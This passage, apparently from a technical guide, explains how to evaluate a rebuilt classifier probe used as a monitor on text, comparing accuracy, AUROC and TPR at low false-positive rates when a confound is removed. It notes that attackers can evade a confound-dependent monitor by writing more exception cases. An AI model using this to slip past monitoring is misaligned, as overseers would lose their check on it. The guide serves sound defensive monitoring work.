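Rebuilding often lowers in-distribution accuracy and raises accuracy on new sources. This is expected when a confound is removed, because using the confound raises accuracy on the original test set. But the original probe may still be the better choice if the confound agrees with the label in most of the text the probe will process. Suppose the original probe is 99% accurate where they agree and 40% accurate on the exceptions, while the rebuilt one is 95% and 90% accurate. If exceptions make up 5% of the text, the original probe is right 96.1% of the time and the rebuilt one 94.8%. The rebuilt probe is more accurate overall only if exceptions exceed about 7%. For a monitor that attackers will try to evade, accuracy on the exceptions matters more than their current share suggests, because attackers can write more of them.

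If AUROC improves but TPR at 1% FPR doesn't, the rebuilt probe probably ranks typical examples better but still gives very high scores to a few negatives. These negatives set the threshold, so the builder should read them. If most describe fire drills, for example, the dataset needs more harmless texts about fire. The two measures can also move in opposite directions, as they did with David and Fomin's A/B instruction on Llama.

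An unchanged TPR can also be due to chance when the test set is small. With 300 negatives, the three highest scores determine the threshold, and the true false-positive rate at that threshold could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.4%. With 3,000 negatives, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.4%.

If the rebuilt version gains only on the reversed cells, the builder should check accuracy on the natural texts in which the correlate disagrees with the label. If those texts make up 5% of the set, a gain of 50 points on them raises overall accuracy by only 2.5 points, which may be hard to see. If there is no gain even on those texts, the rebuilt probe may have learned the style of the reversed cells, or the errors on natural text may have another cause. If the rebuilt version gains on natural text but not on the reversed cells, the improvement probably comes from more varied examples, and the probe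 still depends on the confound.
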